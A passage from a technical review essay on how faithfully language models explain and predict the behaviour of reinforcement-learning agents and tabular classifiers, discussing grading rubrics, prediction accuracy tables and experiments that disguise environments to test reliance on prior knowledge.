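The rule that an unsound explanation gets no fidelity points accounts for part of this agreement, but not all of it, because a sound explanation can still get a 0 or 1 for fidelity. For a comparison with automatic judges, Belouadah and colleagues report the experts' grades for 198 Lunar Lander explanations, apparently from all the methods in the study. Soundness was 0 for 38 of them, and fidelity was also 0 for 38. These must be the same 38, since every unsound explanation gets a 0 for fidelity. So the experts found no sound explanation that missed the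 agent's reasons entirely. The counts differed only at the higher grades, with 140 explanations getting a 2 for fidelity and 148 getting a 2 for soundness.

The apparent lack of sensible but irrelevant reasons in the language models' explanations may come from the prompt rather than from the models' ability to avoid them. The prompt tells the explainer to address the action's effect on every variable in the lander's state except the two leg flags. An explainer that does this will name the top two features in almost any mid-air state, whatever the attribution contains. If it made no mistakes, it would get a 2 for fidelity unless the experts marked it down for the extra features.

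The explainer can also copy the top features from the attribution in its prompt. Two further conditions would have helped separate copying from inference. One would leave the attribution out of the prompt and use it only for grading. The other would shuffle the attribution's numbers among the features before giving it to the explainer. An explanation built around the shuffled numbers would indicate copying, while one that contradicted them would indicate that the explainer was drawing on something else, such as the mechanics.

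If the explainer's job is to translate an attribution into words, copying isn't a fault, but the score then measures only the quality of the translation. *How good is my story?* (2024) takes this approach to programs that make predictions from tables of data. One language model turns a table of SHAP values into a narrative, and a second extracts the narrative's claims so that researchers can compare them with the table. Faithfulness here means agreement with the material that the first model received. The narrative may also contain assumptions that the first model added from general knowledge. The table can neither confirm nor refute these, so the paper explores other measures for them. In our example, "which keeps the craft steady enough to land safely" is such an assumption, because the attribution assigns a number to the tilt but contains nothing about what the agent was trying to do with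 it.

The hand-written landing routine in the simulator's source file shows how much can go wrong in that addition. In our lander's state, the routine fires the left engine because its correction is 0.30. The correction is a simple sum, so Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros would divide it exactly into 0.15 for horizontal speed and 0.05 each for horizontal position, tilt and angular velocity. Suppose an explainer writes that the left engine "counteracts the positive horizontal speed, the negative tilt and the negative angular velocity, so that the craft comes in slow and level". The effects and the goal are correct, and the explanation names the largest contributor and two of the three tied for second. It would probably get a 2 for both soundness and fidelity. But the routine's target tilt is +0.40, a lean back towards the pad, rather than level. If the craft already had a tilt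 of +0.20 and no rotation, with everything else unchanged, the correction would be half of 0.40 − 0.20, or 0.10, and the routine would fire the left engine again and tilt the craft further, while a reader who believed the explanation would expect the opposite.

The rubric also doesn't account for an agent's mistakes. An explanation can earn a 2 for soundness only if it shows how the action helps the agent pursue its goal, and the rubric lists "The agent pushes left to move away from the pad" as an example of a 0 because it contradicts the goal. If a badly trained agent really did steer away from the pad, a faithful explanation would get a 0 for soundness and therefore a 0 for fidelity, while an invented explanation of how the move helps might score higher. This may have mattered little here if the agents were competent and made no blunders in the 15 states.

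Even when an explanation names the right features, a fidelity score of 1 can mean different things. The explanation may be true but name only the tilt and omit the angular velocity, or it may name both but be vague about how they mattered. Belouadah and colleagues were inspired by *LLMs for XAI* (2024), which separates soundness from completeness. Its completeness score is 0 if the narrative misses some of the features it was given, 1 if it describes them all without their exact values, and 2 if it includes the values. According to the paper, a 1 may be better than a 2 for some audiences. Someone who wants a quick reason for firing the left engine may prefer to hear only about the tilt, but that explanation would score a point lower on fidelity under Belouadah and colleagues' rubric.

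### What made Lunar Lander harder

Lunar Lander has more variables than CartPole, so an explainer has more chances to make a mistake, and one mistake is enough for a 0. We can estimate the size of this effect by assuming that an explanation makes one claim about each variable, four in CartPole and six for a lander in mid-air, and that the claims are right or wrong independently. If 9% of GPT-4o's CartPole explanations are unsound, about 2.3% of its claims must be wrong, because 0.977⁴ is about 0.91. At the same rate, 13% of explanations with six claims would be unsound. The actual share was about 42%, which requires an error rate of 8.7% per claim. On these assumptions, the extra variables explain about 4 of the 33 percentage points by which unsound explanations increased from CartPole to Lunar Lander, and GPT-4o must also have made more mistakes per claim.

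One likely source of such mistakes is the sign rules. To explain a side engine, a language model has to read the sign of the tilt, recall which engine counteracts it, and do the same for the rotation and the drift, which may point in different directions. The Lunar Lander prompt contains a warning about only one mistake, a sign error of this kind, so the researchers presumably saw it often. In the same study, LLaMA 8B's Lunar Lander score rose from 0.48 to 1.90 after training on 500 example explanations. This suggests that the model had lacked practice with the lander's rules more than a general ability to handle complexity, although the examples would also have taught it the kind of answer that graders liked.

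Some of the explanations graded unsound may have been correct. In one of the rubric's examples, the claim that the left engine counters a "right tilt" scores 0. Our lander's tilt of −0.10 is a lean to the right, so an explainer that correctly put the number into words would have written what the example marks as wrong. How often this happened depends on how literally the experts applied the example and on whether the explainers described the tilt in words or by its sign.

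The prompt also simplifies the lander's mechanics. It describes the left engine by one fixed rule, but according to the Farama Foundation, a bug in the simulator makes the side thrusters change position on the craft's body as it tilts, so their turning force depends on the angle. An explanation that accounted for the bug would be more accurate than the standard used to grade it. The fixed rule is probably good enough for small tilts.

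CartPole and Lunar Lander differ in too many ways to tell which difference made the explanations worse, but varying Lunar Lander alone would allow a cleaner comparison. One simulator setting replaces the four actions with continuous throttles but keeps the eight state variables. Another adds wind, which pushes the craft but does not appear in the state, so it would introduce hidden information without changing the state variables or the controls. Researchers could grade explanations of agents trained under each setting to see which change makes the explanations worse.

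Suntharamoorthy and colleagues collected 47 failures in Frozen Lake and 44 in Lunar Lander and asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to explain them. GPT-5 then scored the explanations, and their average quality was about the same in both environments. This is consistent with the drop from CartPole to Lunar Lander, because explaining a crash is a different task from explaining why an engine fired once. In a crash, the large tilt and high speed are easy to see in the final steps. The average also combines six qualities, including conciseness and readability, so it could hide a difference in correctness alone. But the result is evidence against the idea that Lunar Lander is hard to explain whatever the question.

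### Newer models and exact answers

Since o1-preview already received full marks, the test cannot show whether any later model is better. Nobody appears to have repeated it with models released in 2026. Repeating it with the same states and rubric would probably produce all twos, which would mean only that the models describe the engines correctly and mention the main features.

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, point out that researchers, including Belouadah and colleagues, have so far judged language models' explanations of policies only against approximate references. They instead ask questions with exact answers. A model checker, a program that works through every state of a formally described environment, computes the highest probability of eventually reaching the goal from each state and after each action. The language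 model gets a description of the environment and a state and has to say, for example, which action is best, which is worst, which of two states is safer, or whether a set of states contains one from which the goal cannot be reached. The researchers tested up to 20 cases per type of question and favoured those that were difficult according to the exact values, such as pairs of states with almost equal chances of success.

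On average across seven environments, Qwen3.5, a reasoning model from February 2026, passed 85% of the tests and Gemma 4 31B passed 70%. Random answers passed 51%, and the very small Gemma 3 1B passed 43%.

| Environment | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| River-crossing puzzle (wolf, goat and cabbage) | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Water-measuring puzzle | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
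| Pickup and delivery with uncertain movement | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Stock trading | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Reservoir control | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Job scheduling with uncertain durations | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

A reasoning model of 2026 still makes mistakes when the questions are hard enough. In job scheduling, Qwen3.5 did barely better than random answers, and it picked the best action in only 25% of the difficult states. In Frozen Lake, which has only 16 squares, both of the larger models found the best move in just 55% of cases. Because the agent can slip, the safest move can be to push against a wall, which makes the task harder than it looks.

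Qwen3.5 did best in the two classic puzzles and worse in all five environments where chance plays a part. This doesn't establish that randomness is the kind of complexity that lowers scores, because Gemma 4 31B shows no such pattern and the puzzles are famous, so Qwen3.5 may have known their solutions. The averages are also rough. In four environments, the scores for two question types are always exactly 0 or 1, even for random answers, which suggests that each score rests on a single case. In three of those four environments, one such case can change the average by 0.14.

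These tests are closer to measuring soundness than fidelity, because Gross and Spieker ask about the best possible behaviour in the environment rather than the behaviour of a particular agent. Their claim that a language model which fails such questions cannot faithfully explain any policy in that environment seems too strong. The CartPole agent that pushes left at the edge of the screen never learned that the edge matters, so one can explain its push faithfully without knowing the best move there. But an explainer that can't identify the best move would have trouble recognising that the push was a mistake. It might then invent an advantage for the action, and an expert who believed the explanation could give it full marks under the rubric above.

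## Whether language models can predict what the agent does

Anyone can check a prediction against a recording of what the agent did, but an expert may accept an invented reason for an action. Lu and colleagues used such checks in their 2024 study. They recorded trained agents on seven control tasks (the appendix lists eight) and put about 2,000 queries to GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The models reasoned step by step and then made the predictions themselves, whereas in simulatability tests a reader of the explanation makes them.

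Each prompt ends with one of four questions about the recorded history. The model has to predict the agent's next action in a new state, infer the action the agent has just taken, predict how the state will change next, or infer how it changed before. For the questions about state changes, the model only has to classify each number in the state as rising, falling or staying the same.

One of the MountainCar recordings shows how much these questions differ. The car is at −0.40838, slightly to the right of the valley floor, and is moving right at 0.001745. One step later its speed is −0.000102. The prompt includes the equation of motion:

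new speed = old speed + 0.001 × (action − 1) − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)

Action 0 accelerates left, 1 does nothing and 2 accelerates right. The speed fell by 0.001847, and gravity accounts for 0.000847 of that. The remaining 0.001 comes from the engine pushing left, so the last action was 0. Working this out takes arithmetic but no knowledge of the agent. To predict the next action, the model also has to know something about how this agent drives.

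The table gives average accuracies for prompts that number each step. For actions, guessing means picking at random from the three actions, or from ten ranges of torque in Pendulum. For states, it means picking "rises" or "falls" at random for each number in the state. This assumes that an answer counted as correct only if every number was right.

| Question and environment | Guessing | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
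|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next action, MountainCar | 33% | 81% | 69% | 87% |
| Next action, Acrobot | 33% | 46% | 45% | 65% |
| Next action, Pendulum | 10% | 17% | 4% | 12% |
| Last action, MountainCar | 33% | 80% | 74% | 77% |
| Last action, Acrobot | 33% | 45% | 42% | 55% |
| Last action, Pendulum | 10% | 21% | 2% | 14% |
| Next state, MountainCar | 25% | 37% | 34% | 41% |
| Next state, Acrobot | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
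| Next state, Pendulum | 12.5% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| Last state, MountainCar | 25% | 32% | 22% | 35% |
| Last state, Acrobot | 1.6% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Last state, Pendulum | 12.5% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 7.6% |

All three models predicted the agent's actions in MountainCar far better than chance. They did worse in Acrobot, and since both environments have three actions, a lower chance of guessing correctly can't explain the drop. They also did worse in FetchPickAndPlace, where a robot arm lifts a block to a target. When predicting the next state, they did better than a coin flip only in MountainCar. A model could therefore predict an agent's actions fairly well but their effects poorly.

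Even the MountainCar scores for predicting actions are less impressive than they look, because agents often repeat the same action. If the car changed its action five times in 100 steps, a program that always predicted a repeat of the previous action would be right about 95% of the time without any information about the hill, and 87% would be a poor result by comparison.

The form of the answer also affects accuracy. GPT-3.5 was right 39.19% of the time when it had to name the range containing the pendulum's next torque, but 56.82% of the time when it gave a number and the researchers sorted it into a range. (Both figures are far above the average in the table, so they probably come from a more favourable setting.) The torque can go from −2 to 2, so a model that predicts 0.5 has to work out that this lies in the seventh of ten ranges. Some wrong predictions may come from this conversion rather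 than from ignorance of the agent.

### The effect of a longer history

Accuracy rose steeply over the first few steps of history and then levelled off, though in some cases, such as Llama 3 70B, it fell again. In Acrobot, a longer history made little difference to predictions of the state, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the more complex relationships in the data.

A few steps are enough to see that the car is currently pushing left. The language model needs a much longer window to learn when the agent changes direction, because a run of 100 steps contains few reversals and a short window may contain none. The longer histories contained this information, but the models apparently made little use of it. An ideal reasoner could ignore any steps that didn't help, so where accuracy fell, it fell because of how the language model used the history.

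Numbering the steps raised Llama 3 8B's score for predicting the next action in MountainCar from 59% to 69% and GPT-3.5's from 75% to 81%. The numbers give no information about the agent, so the models had probably been failing to track their position in the list of steps. In Acrobot, numbering changed all three scores by less than three points, and two fell slightly.

Lu and colleagues also removed the task description but left the recorded numbers unchanged. Most scores in MountainCar and Acrobot dropped considerably. So the models were predicting partly from what the task requires, which works as long as the agent does what the task requires.

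### Correct predictions with wrong reasons

The researchers also read the models' answers for 50 MountainCar steps and counted the errors by type. A single answer could contain several.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | All three models worried that the car might overshoot the flag, although passing it is the goal |
| Logic | Llama 3 70B found it unclear why the agent would accelerate right when the car was still too slow to reach the flag |
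| History | GPT-3.5 wrote that the agent had been accelerating right, when its last three actions were all to the left |
| Physics | Llama 3 70B wrote that the car could conserve momentum near the right hill by switching off its engine |
| Mathematics | Llama 3 8B wrote that the car was moving right while its position went from −0.4085 to −0.4104 |
| Missing information | Llama 3 8B did not realise that the car has to go left first to gather speed |

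Llama 3 8B made the most errors, although its answers were the shortest. Mistakes with minus signs were common but seldom made the final decision much worse, so a model could misread the car's position and still choose the right action.

Of the three models, Llama 3 70B was the best at predicting the car's next action, but it rarely mentioned that the car has to go left to gather momentum, which is the main reason for driving away from the flag. GPT-3.5 mentioned this often, and Llama 3 8B never did. Choosing the best predictor to explain the car's actions would therefore have meant choosing a model that rarely gave this reason.

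A correct prediction is weak evidence that the reasons given with it are right, but a wrong one is more informative. If a language model keeps failing to predict an agent, even when it can answer in a convenient form, it probably has no working model of that agent, and its explanations deserve little trust however sensible they sound. It might still explain an action correctly after seeing it, since recognising a reason is easier than predicting a choice, but a reader could not tell when it had.

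### Agents that act badly

GPT-3.5's accuracy was 60% in the manual review and 67% in the automatic comparison with the recording. The gap arose because the agent sometimes acted illogically, and when GPT-3.5 predicted such an action, the program counted the prediction as correct but the reviewer marked it wrong. The size of the gap means little, since seven percentage points over 50 steps is only three or four answers. The automatic comparison is the relevant one for faithfulness because it checked predictions against what the agent did, while the reviewer checked them against what a sensible agent would have done.

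The agent's mistakes included turning around at the wrong moment, and the recording above may be an example. The car was moving right when the agent pushed left. Pushing right would have added only about 0.00015 of speed in that step, and gravity is stronger than the engine a little further up the slope, so turning back at once may have saved time. Or the agent may have turned too early and lost speed it could have used. In either case, an explainer that assumes the agent is sensible will write that the car turned back to gather momentum. If the turn was a mistake, that explanation hides an error the engineer needs to know about and leads them to expect well-timed turns elsewhere.

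Lu and colleagues' prompts encourage the assumption that the agent acts well by describing it as "optimally trained for solving the given task". The rewards in MountainCar provide no evidence against this assumption, because the agent gets −1 at every step, whether it drives well or badly. Rewards that vary can provide information that a record of movements lacks. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model worked out the structure of several grid worlds from actions and observations with the names removed, but it never recognised lava as a hazard because the records showed no rewards.

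*Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, concludes that the models' existing beliefs about optimal behaviour limit how well they understand an agent. There is better evidence for such a bias in predictions about people. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested models' predictions of thousands of choices people made between gambles. Offered $5 for certain or an even chance of $12, someone who maximises expected value takes the gamble, which is worth $6 on average, but many people would take the $5. People's actual choices correlated with the option with the higher expected value at 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with that option at 0.28 when the model answered directly and at 0.94 when it reasoned step by step.

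Chain-of-thought prompting raised the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices from 0.48 to 0.61, but it also led the model to predict much more rational choices than people actually made. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what the people had chosen. This suggests an easy test for explanations of control agents. The same recording could be presented twice, once as the work of a fully trained agent and once as that of a half-trained one. If the explanations of the agent's mistakes improved under the second description, the explainer had been relying on the assumption that the agent was competent.

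Some methods adopt the assumption deliberately. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), a language model fills in the details of an agent that forms consistent beliefs and acts efficiently. Without some assumption of this kind, even an observer who can predict every action cannot infer the agent's goal from its behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this is because, for any reward function, some way of planning leads to exactly the observed policy. The car's early turn fits an agent that wants to reach the flag and times its turns badly, but it also fits one that plans perfectly and is rewarded for exactly the actions it takes.

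The problem is less severe for control agents than for people, because researchers wrote the reward function. They can work out that an action was a mistake by that standard, but they still don't know why the network made it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separates three possible causes of a poor action: the agent has the state wrong, it prefers the wrong states, or it fails to act on adequate beliefs and preferences. To tell these apart, the study trains probes, small programs that try to read the agent's beliefs about the state from its internal activations. Its agent is a language model in a grid world, but the same three causes could lie behind the car's early turn, and an explainer that sees only the recording would have trouble distinguishing them.

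### Newer models

No one seems to have put Lu and colleagues' four questions to language models released in 2025 or 2026. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 are so far behind current models that their accuracies are a poor guide to what a prompt can achieve today. The closest tests differ from the original in either the models or the question.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, asked a language model to choose between a real and a random candidate for the next observation, or for the action that had led to it. The model did relatively poorly on both, even though random guessing would have been right half the time. The environments included web pages, a robot arm and the dungeon game NetHack, so the weakness was not confined to Lu and colleagues' physics tasks.

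*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of predicting an agent's next action. One was to show a language model the observed states and ask it for the next action. Another was to have a language model write many short Python programs that could have produced the behaviour, and then weight each program by how well it fitted. If there are four possible moves and a program is allowed to be wrong 10% of the time, it gives its predicted move a probability of 0.9 and each other move 0.033. If two programs are equally probable to begin with, one that matches nine of ten observed moves ends up 27² = 729 times as probable as one that matches seven.

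The programs predicted up to 50% more accurately than the competing methods, which included asking a language model directly for a prediction. This approach doesn't need the agent to behave sensibly, because a program can describe walking in a pointless circle as easily as pursuing a goal. The grid-world comparison favours the approach, though, because ten hand-written programs produced the behaviour being predicted. It also did well in a household simulator where the agents were language models. But the language models making the predictions were small ones from 2024, with at most 16 billion weights, so the study does not show how well a current model would do if asked directly.

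The results for 2026 models cover how well they predict what an environment does, not what an agent will choose. *EnvSimBench* (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a state, an action and the code that carries out the action, and asked them to predict the result. When the action changed nothing, every model was right at least 99% of the time. When it changed the state, accuracy ranged from 10% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 22–23% for the best models. A program that always answered "no change" would have shown much the same pattern. The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may partly explain the low accuracy.

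Models that reason at length seem to do better, at least when they choose what to predict. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) examined the turns in which a language model working on software tasks explicitly predicted, in its reasoning, how the environment would respond. The model's predictions were right 69.9% of the time, and 78.3% after it was trained to predict environments. A model may make such predictions mostly when it is confident, whereas Lu and colleagues asked for one at every step.

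## Whether explanations rest on the data or on prior knowledge

CartPole and Lunar Lander are standard exercises in reinforcement learning, and their documentation, source code and many tutorials on solving them are on the web. A language model has therefore probably read how a good lander flies before it is shown a particular flight. Given only the environment's name and the fact that the agent fired the left engine, it could write that the agent was correcting a lean and steering back to the pad. It could also infer this from our lander's eight numbers, so a grader who sees only the explanation can't tell whether the model used the numbers or described what landers usually do.

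A short test may not show whether a language model is reciting textbook reasons instead of using the data. If a network fires its engines for the textbook reason in 90% of states, about one in five tests on 15 random states would include no state where that reason is wrong (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21).

Some prior knowledge is useful. If a prompt lists a tilt of −0.10 but does not describe what the engines do, the explainer has to supply the mechanics from memory. It becomes a problem when the explainer also supplies the agent's reasons from memory. Researchers have looked for this by hiding the environment's identity from the explainer, and by changing the model being explained so that common knowledge about it is wrong.

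### Crashes with and without the environment's name

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues had GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 each explain 47 failures in Frozen Lake and 44 in Lunar Lander, once from a short prompt and once from a long one, for a total of 546 explanations. The short Lunar Lander prompt contains the environment's name, the state variables in order, the last 50 steps and a request for a short and precise analysis. The long prompt adds the environment's documentation. GPT-5 then scored every explanation on how well it followed the prompt's instructions and on its correctness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance and coherence. It graded correctness by comparing each explanation with a human-written one.

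Explanations from short prompts scored higher on all six qualities, but the gap was large only for following instructions and conciseness. One of the researchers read all the explanations and found that the most common fault was ignoring the request to be brief. Short prompts therefore did better largely because a model given several pages of documentation tends to write more.

Correctness changed little, and the direction of the change varied by model. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were correct more often with the short prompt, and Llama 3.2 with the long one. Perhaps the two larger models already knew the documentation and were only distracted by it, while Llama 3.2 learned something from it. But the same pattern would appear if the larger models could work out what had happened from the 50 steps alone, without remembering anything about the simulator.

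To distinguish between these possibilities, the researchers disguised Lunar Lander by removing its name from the prompt and reversing the order of the state values. Our lander's state would then read (0, 0, −0.05, −0.10, −0.40, 0.30, 0.60, 0.20). The three models explained the 44 crashes again, producing 132 more explanations. Correctness fell for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 and rose for DeepSeek-R1. The other scores held steady or improved, especially those for conciseness and following instructions. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues consider these results consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 using prior knowledge of the environment and DeepSeek-R1 relying more on the recorded steps.

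They also found that overall quality stayed stable or improved slightly under the disguise, but this score averages six qualities, so it can rise while the explanations become less true. If correctness fell by 0.10, conciseness and following instructions each rose by 0.15, and the other three stayed the same, the average would rise by about 0.03, even though the explanations would be worse for someone who wants to know why a lander crashed.

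The researchers suspect that the disguise was too weak, because the scores changed only modestly. They describe no changes beyond the missing name and the reversed order. If the prompt still contained "Fire main engine" and labels for leg contact, as the undisguised one did, a language model would hardly need the name to recognise a lander. Even without those labels, eight numbers with two flags at one end, and a final reward of −100, could be enough to identify the environment. A stable score may then mean only that the model recognised the environment despite the disguise.

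A falling score is ambiguous too. An explainer that can't identify which number is the tilt has lost information it needs, so it may misread the record even if it wasn't relying on prior knowledge of Lunar Lander before. The grading may also have contributed. The person's explanation presumably mentions a lander and its tilt, so a more abstract explanation could lose points for correctness even if it described the same events.

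Crashes also make it hard to tell whether an explanation rests on the data or on prior knowledge, because so many of them fit the same description. "The lander tilted too far and hit the ground out of control" would be true of a large share of failures, whatever the 50 steps contained. In the last step of the sample record, the tilt is 2.06 radians, or 118 degrees, and the agent is firing the main engine, which pushes the craft towards the ground once the tilt exceeds 90 degrees. An explainer is unlikely to have got this detail from general knowledge of landers. A simple test would be to grade each explanation a second time against the record of a different crash. Explanations that scored nearly as well against the wrong crash would be too general to have depended on the data.

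### Why the studies disagree about complexity

There was no substantial difference between Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander with either prompt, whereas Belouadah and colleagues found a drop from CartPole to Lunar Lander. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the drop was concentrated in models without special training in reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1 is the only language model in both studies, and its soundness score in the earlier one fell only slightly, from 2.00 in CartPole to 1.93 in Lunar Lander. GPT-5 is newer and also reasons at length before it answers, so it probably would not struggle where DeepSeek-R1 did not. That leaves Llama 3.2, the smallest of the three, as the model most likely to struggle. Its nearest counterpart in the earlier study, LLaMA 3.1 8B, fell from 1.09 to 0.48, a drop of about 0.31 when the grades are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

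A drop of that size in Llama 3.2's correctness could have gone unnoticed. To compare the environments, Suntharamoorthy and colleagues averaged scores over three models and six qualities, so one model's correctness makes up one eighteenth of the result. A fall of 0.31 in that score would lower the average by 0.017, too little to see on their bar chart. If Llama 3.2's helpfulness and relevance had also fallen by 0.31, the average would have dropped by about 0.05, though a small gain in conciseness across the three models could have partly offset this. They show correctness for each model, but with the two environments combined.

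The questions also differed. In the Frozen Lake sample, the map shows the agent directly to the left of a hole, the recorded action is "right", and the next map shows the agent where the hole was. The explainer can find the answer in the maps and the recorded action, without explaining why the network chose to go right. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues note that the policy's quality is mostly irrelevant to their question. Explaining a single action in mid-flight, as in Belouadah and colleagues' study, leaves more room for error, because nothing has gone wrong yet and the explainer has to choose which of the engine's several true effects to mention.

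Frozen Lake is also not obviously the easier environment. In exact tests by Gross and Spieker, who also co-wrote the failure study, Qwen3.5 found the best move in only 73% of Frozen Lake states and Gemma 4 31B in 55%, even when the states were chosen at random rather than for difficulty. So moving from Frozen Lake to Lunar Lander may not have made the explainer's task harder overall.

The choice of models seems the most important of these reasons, because the one model in both studies behaved consistently. Asking GPT-4o to explain the same crashes would test this. If it did as well in Lunar Lander as in Frozen Lake, despite its large drop in performance when explaining single actions, the kind of question would matter more than the kind of model.

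These comparisons may partly measure how familiar a model is with the environment. Frozen Lake, CartPole and Lunar Lander all belong to the same widely used collection, so a model that relied on memory could do well in all of them. Gross and Spieker's results cover less familiar environments. Familiarity could explain why Qwen3.5 did so much worse in job scheduling than in the two classic puzzles. The choice of hard cases does not explain the gap, because Qwen3.5 scored just as low in job scheduling (0.57) on random states.

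However, Gemma 4 31B did worse in both puzzles than in stock trading, although its training data probably contained the puzzles' solutions many times. Gross and Spieker also warn that rewording the description of an environment can shift the scores, so differences in scores between environments may partly come from the prompts. Replacing the wolf, goat and cabbage in the river crossing with unfamiliar passengers would show how much Qwen3.5's score depends on prior knowledge of the puzzle.

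### Stronger disguises

Research on planning and games has used disguises that hide more than a name. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested whether language models could find sequences of actions that solve problems such as stacking blocks or transporting goods, both in their normal form and with symbols that had lost their everyday meaning. GPT-5 solved 205 of the normal problems and 152 of the disguised ones, a drop of 26%. DeepSeek-R1 went from 157 to 93, a drop of 41%, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to none.

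DeepSeek-R1's planning performance fell proportionally more than GPT-5's under the stronger disguise, so it is hard to believe that it explained the disguised lander better because it relies less on familiar words in general. Planning is a different task from explaining a crash, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But the weak disguise may not have removed anything DeepSeek-R1 used, and the shorter prompt may have helped it.

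Removing meaningful words stops the model from recognising a problem it has seen before and from using general knowledge about blocks or trucks. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) separates these effects with a "costumed" version of each problem, which keeps the structure but tells a new story in ordinary words. The programs GPT-4o wrote to solve the problems did as well on the costumed versions as on the originals in every domain but one. The study concludes that language models don't just repeat solutions from their training data, provided the problem has some connection to the real world.

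*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well four models could use the written rules of 35 games to work out how each game's state develops over several steps. Disguising the vocabulary of the rules lowered accuracy only mildly. Random strings lowered it least, generic placeholder terms lowered it more, and unrelated dictionary words lowered it most. The study suggests that models get confused when a word's everyday meaning conflicts with its role in the game, and that random strings are easier to keep apart than similar placeholders. A disguise can therefore lower scores by making symbols hard to track, even if the models were not relying on memory.

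These methods could improve the lander experiment. One prompt could describe the lander as a diving bell settling onto a platform on the seabed, with the same numbers and the same effects for each thruster. Another could call the variables v1 to v8 and the actions A to D, and give their effects in equations so that the explainer lost no information about the mechanics. If explanations stayed correct with the first prompt but not the second, the explainer would need meaningful words but not prior knowledge of Lunar Lander in particular.

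Even the disguised version would leave in place the important assumption that a sensible pilot wants to come down slowly and level. The disguise changes what the explainer knows about the environment but not what the agent does. If the network flies roughly as a good pilot would, an explainer can guess its reasons from any description of a descending craft and still score well.

### Removing the feature that everyone expects

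To show that an explainer is guessing, researchers must have it explain a model for which the obvious guess is wrong. Kim and colleagues did this outside Crafter, with simpler programs that classify people from a table of data. One predicts diabetes, one predicts whether a defendant will reoffend (from the COMPAS dataset), and one rates credit risk. Each combines many decision trees.

For each classifier, Kim and colleagues found the feature that mattered most: glucose level for diabetes, the number of prior crimes for reoffending and the size of the loan for credit. These are also the features one would expect from general knowledge. The researchers then removed that feature from the data and trained a new classifier with the same method and random seed. A language model that uses glucose level to explain the new diabetes classifier's predictions is wrong, because the classifier never receives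 a glucose level.

The score measures how well an explanation predicts the classifier's behavior. An evaluator, the language model Qwen3-8B, derives five tests from each explanation. Each test changes something about the person being classified and states which class the explanation implies. The test succeeds if the change moves the classifier's estimated probability in the implied direction. If the probability moves by less than 0.01, the test earns half a point, and tests that only copy a change stated in the explanation count for less. Random explanations should score about 0.5. Each dataset has 12 questions, and the explainers also ran on Qwen3-8B.

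| Explainer | All datasets, original | All datasets, feature removed | COMPAS, original | COMPAS, feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.74 | 0.60 (0.68 in the text) | 0.78 | 0.44 (0.54 in the text) |
| Language model, free use of tools | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Language model, planned use of tools | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| The same, with each claim tested on the classifier | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
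| TalkToModel, an earlier question-answering system | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

On the original classifiers, the best score (0.74, in the first row) went to an explainer that had no access to the classifier. Its predictions apparently drew on prior knowledge that high glucose suggests diabetes and that the classifier would probably have learned this. On such data, knowledge of the subject can produce a high score for predicting the classifier's behaviour, so Kim and colleagues consider these datasets unsuitable as their main test.

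How far this explainer's faithfulness fell from 0.74 after the removal is uncertain, because the paper's text gives 0.68 and its tables give 0.60. The appendix's breakdown by dataset doesn't resolve the discrepancy. It lists 0.79 for diabetes, 0.44 for COMPAS and 0.66 for credit, which average 0.63, or 0.66 if the text's figure of 0.54 for COMPAS is used instead. Every other faithfulness average in that table matches its rows. The drop is therefore between 0.06 and 0.14. Since guessing scores 0.5, the explainer lost between a quarter and somewhat more than half of its advantage over chance. Kim and colleagues have released their outputs and scripts that recompute the tables, so it should be possible to find the correct value.

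For diabetes, the explainer's score rose from 0.71 to 0.79 even though glucose had been removed. Perhaps the new classifier relied on other features whose influence is just as easy to guess, such as weight or age. Nearly all of the evidence for reliance on prior knowledge comes from COMPAS, with a smaller contribution from credit, where the score fell from 0.74 to 0.66.

Missing dataset descriptions are another possible explanation for the COMPAS result. The prompts for two of the explainers lacked the description that the other methods received, and these two had the largest drops on COMPAS. One had no tools, but the other could query the classifier freely and its score still fell from 0.73 to 0.55. An explainer may not need a description to see what matters when the table includes the number of prior crimes. Without that column, it may have had trouble telling what the remaining columns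 meant, which would lower its score even if it made no false assumption about prior crimes.

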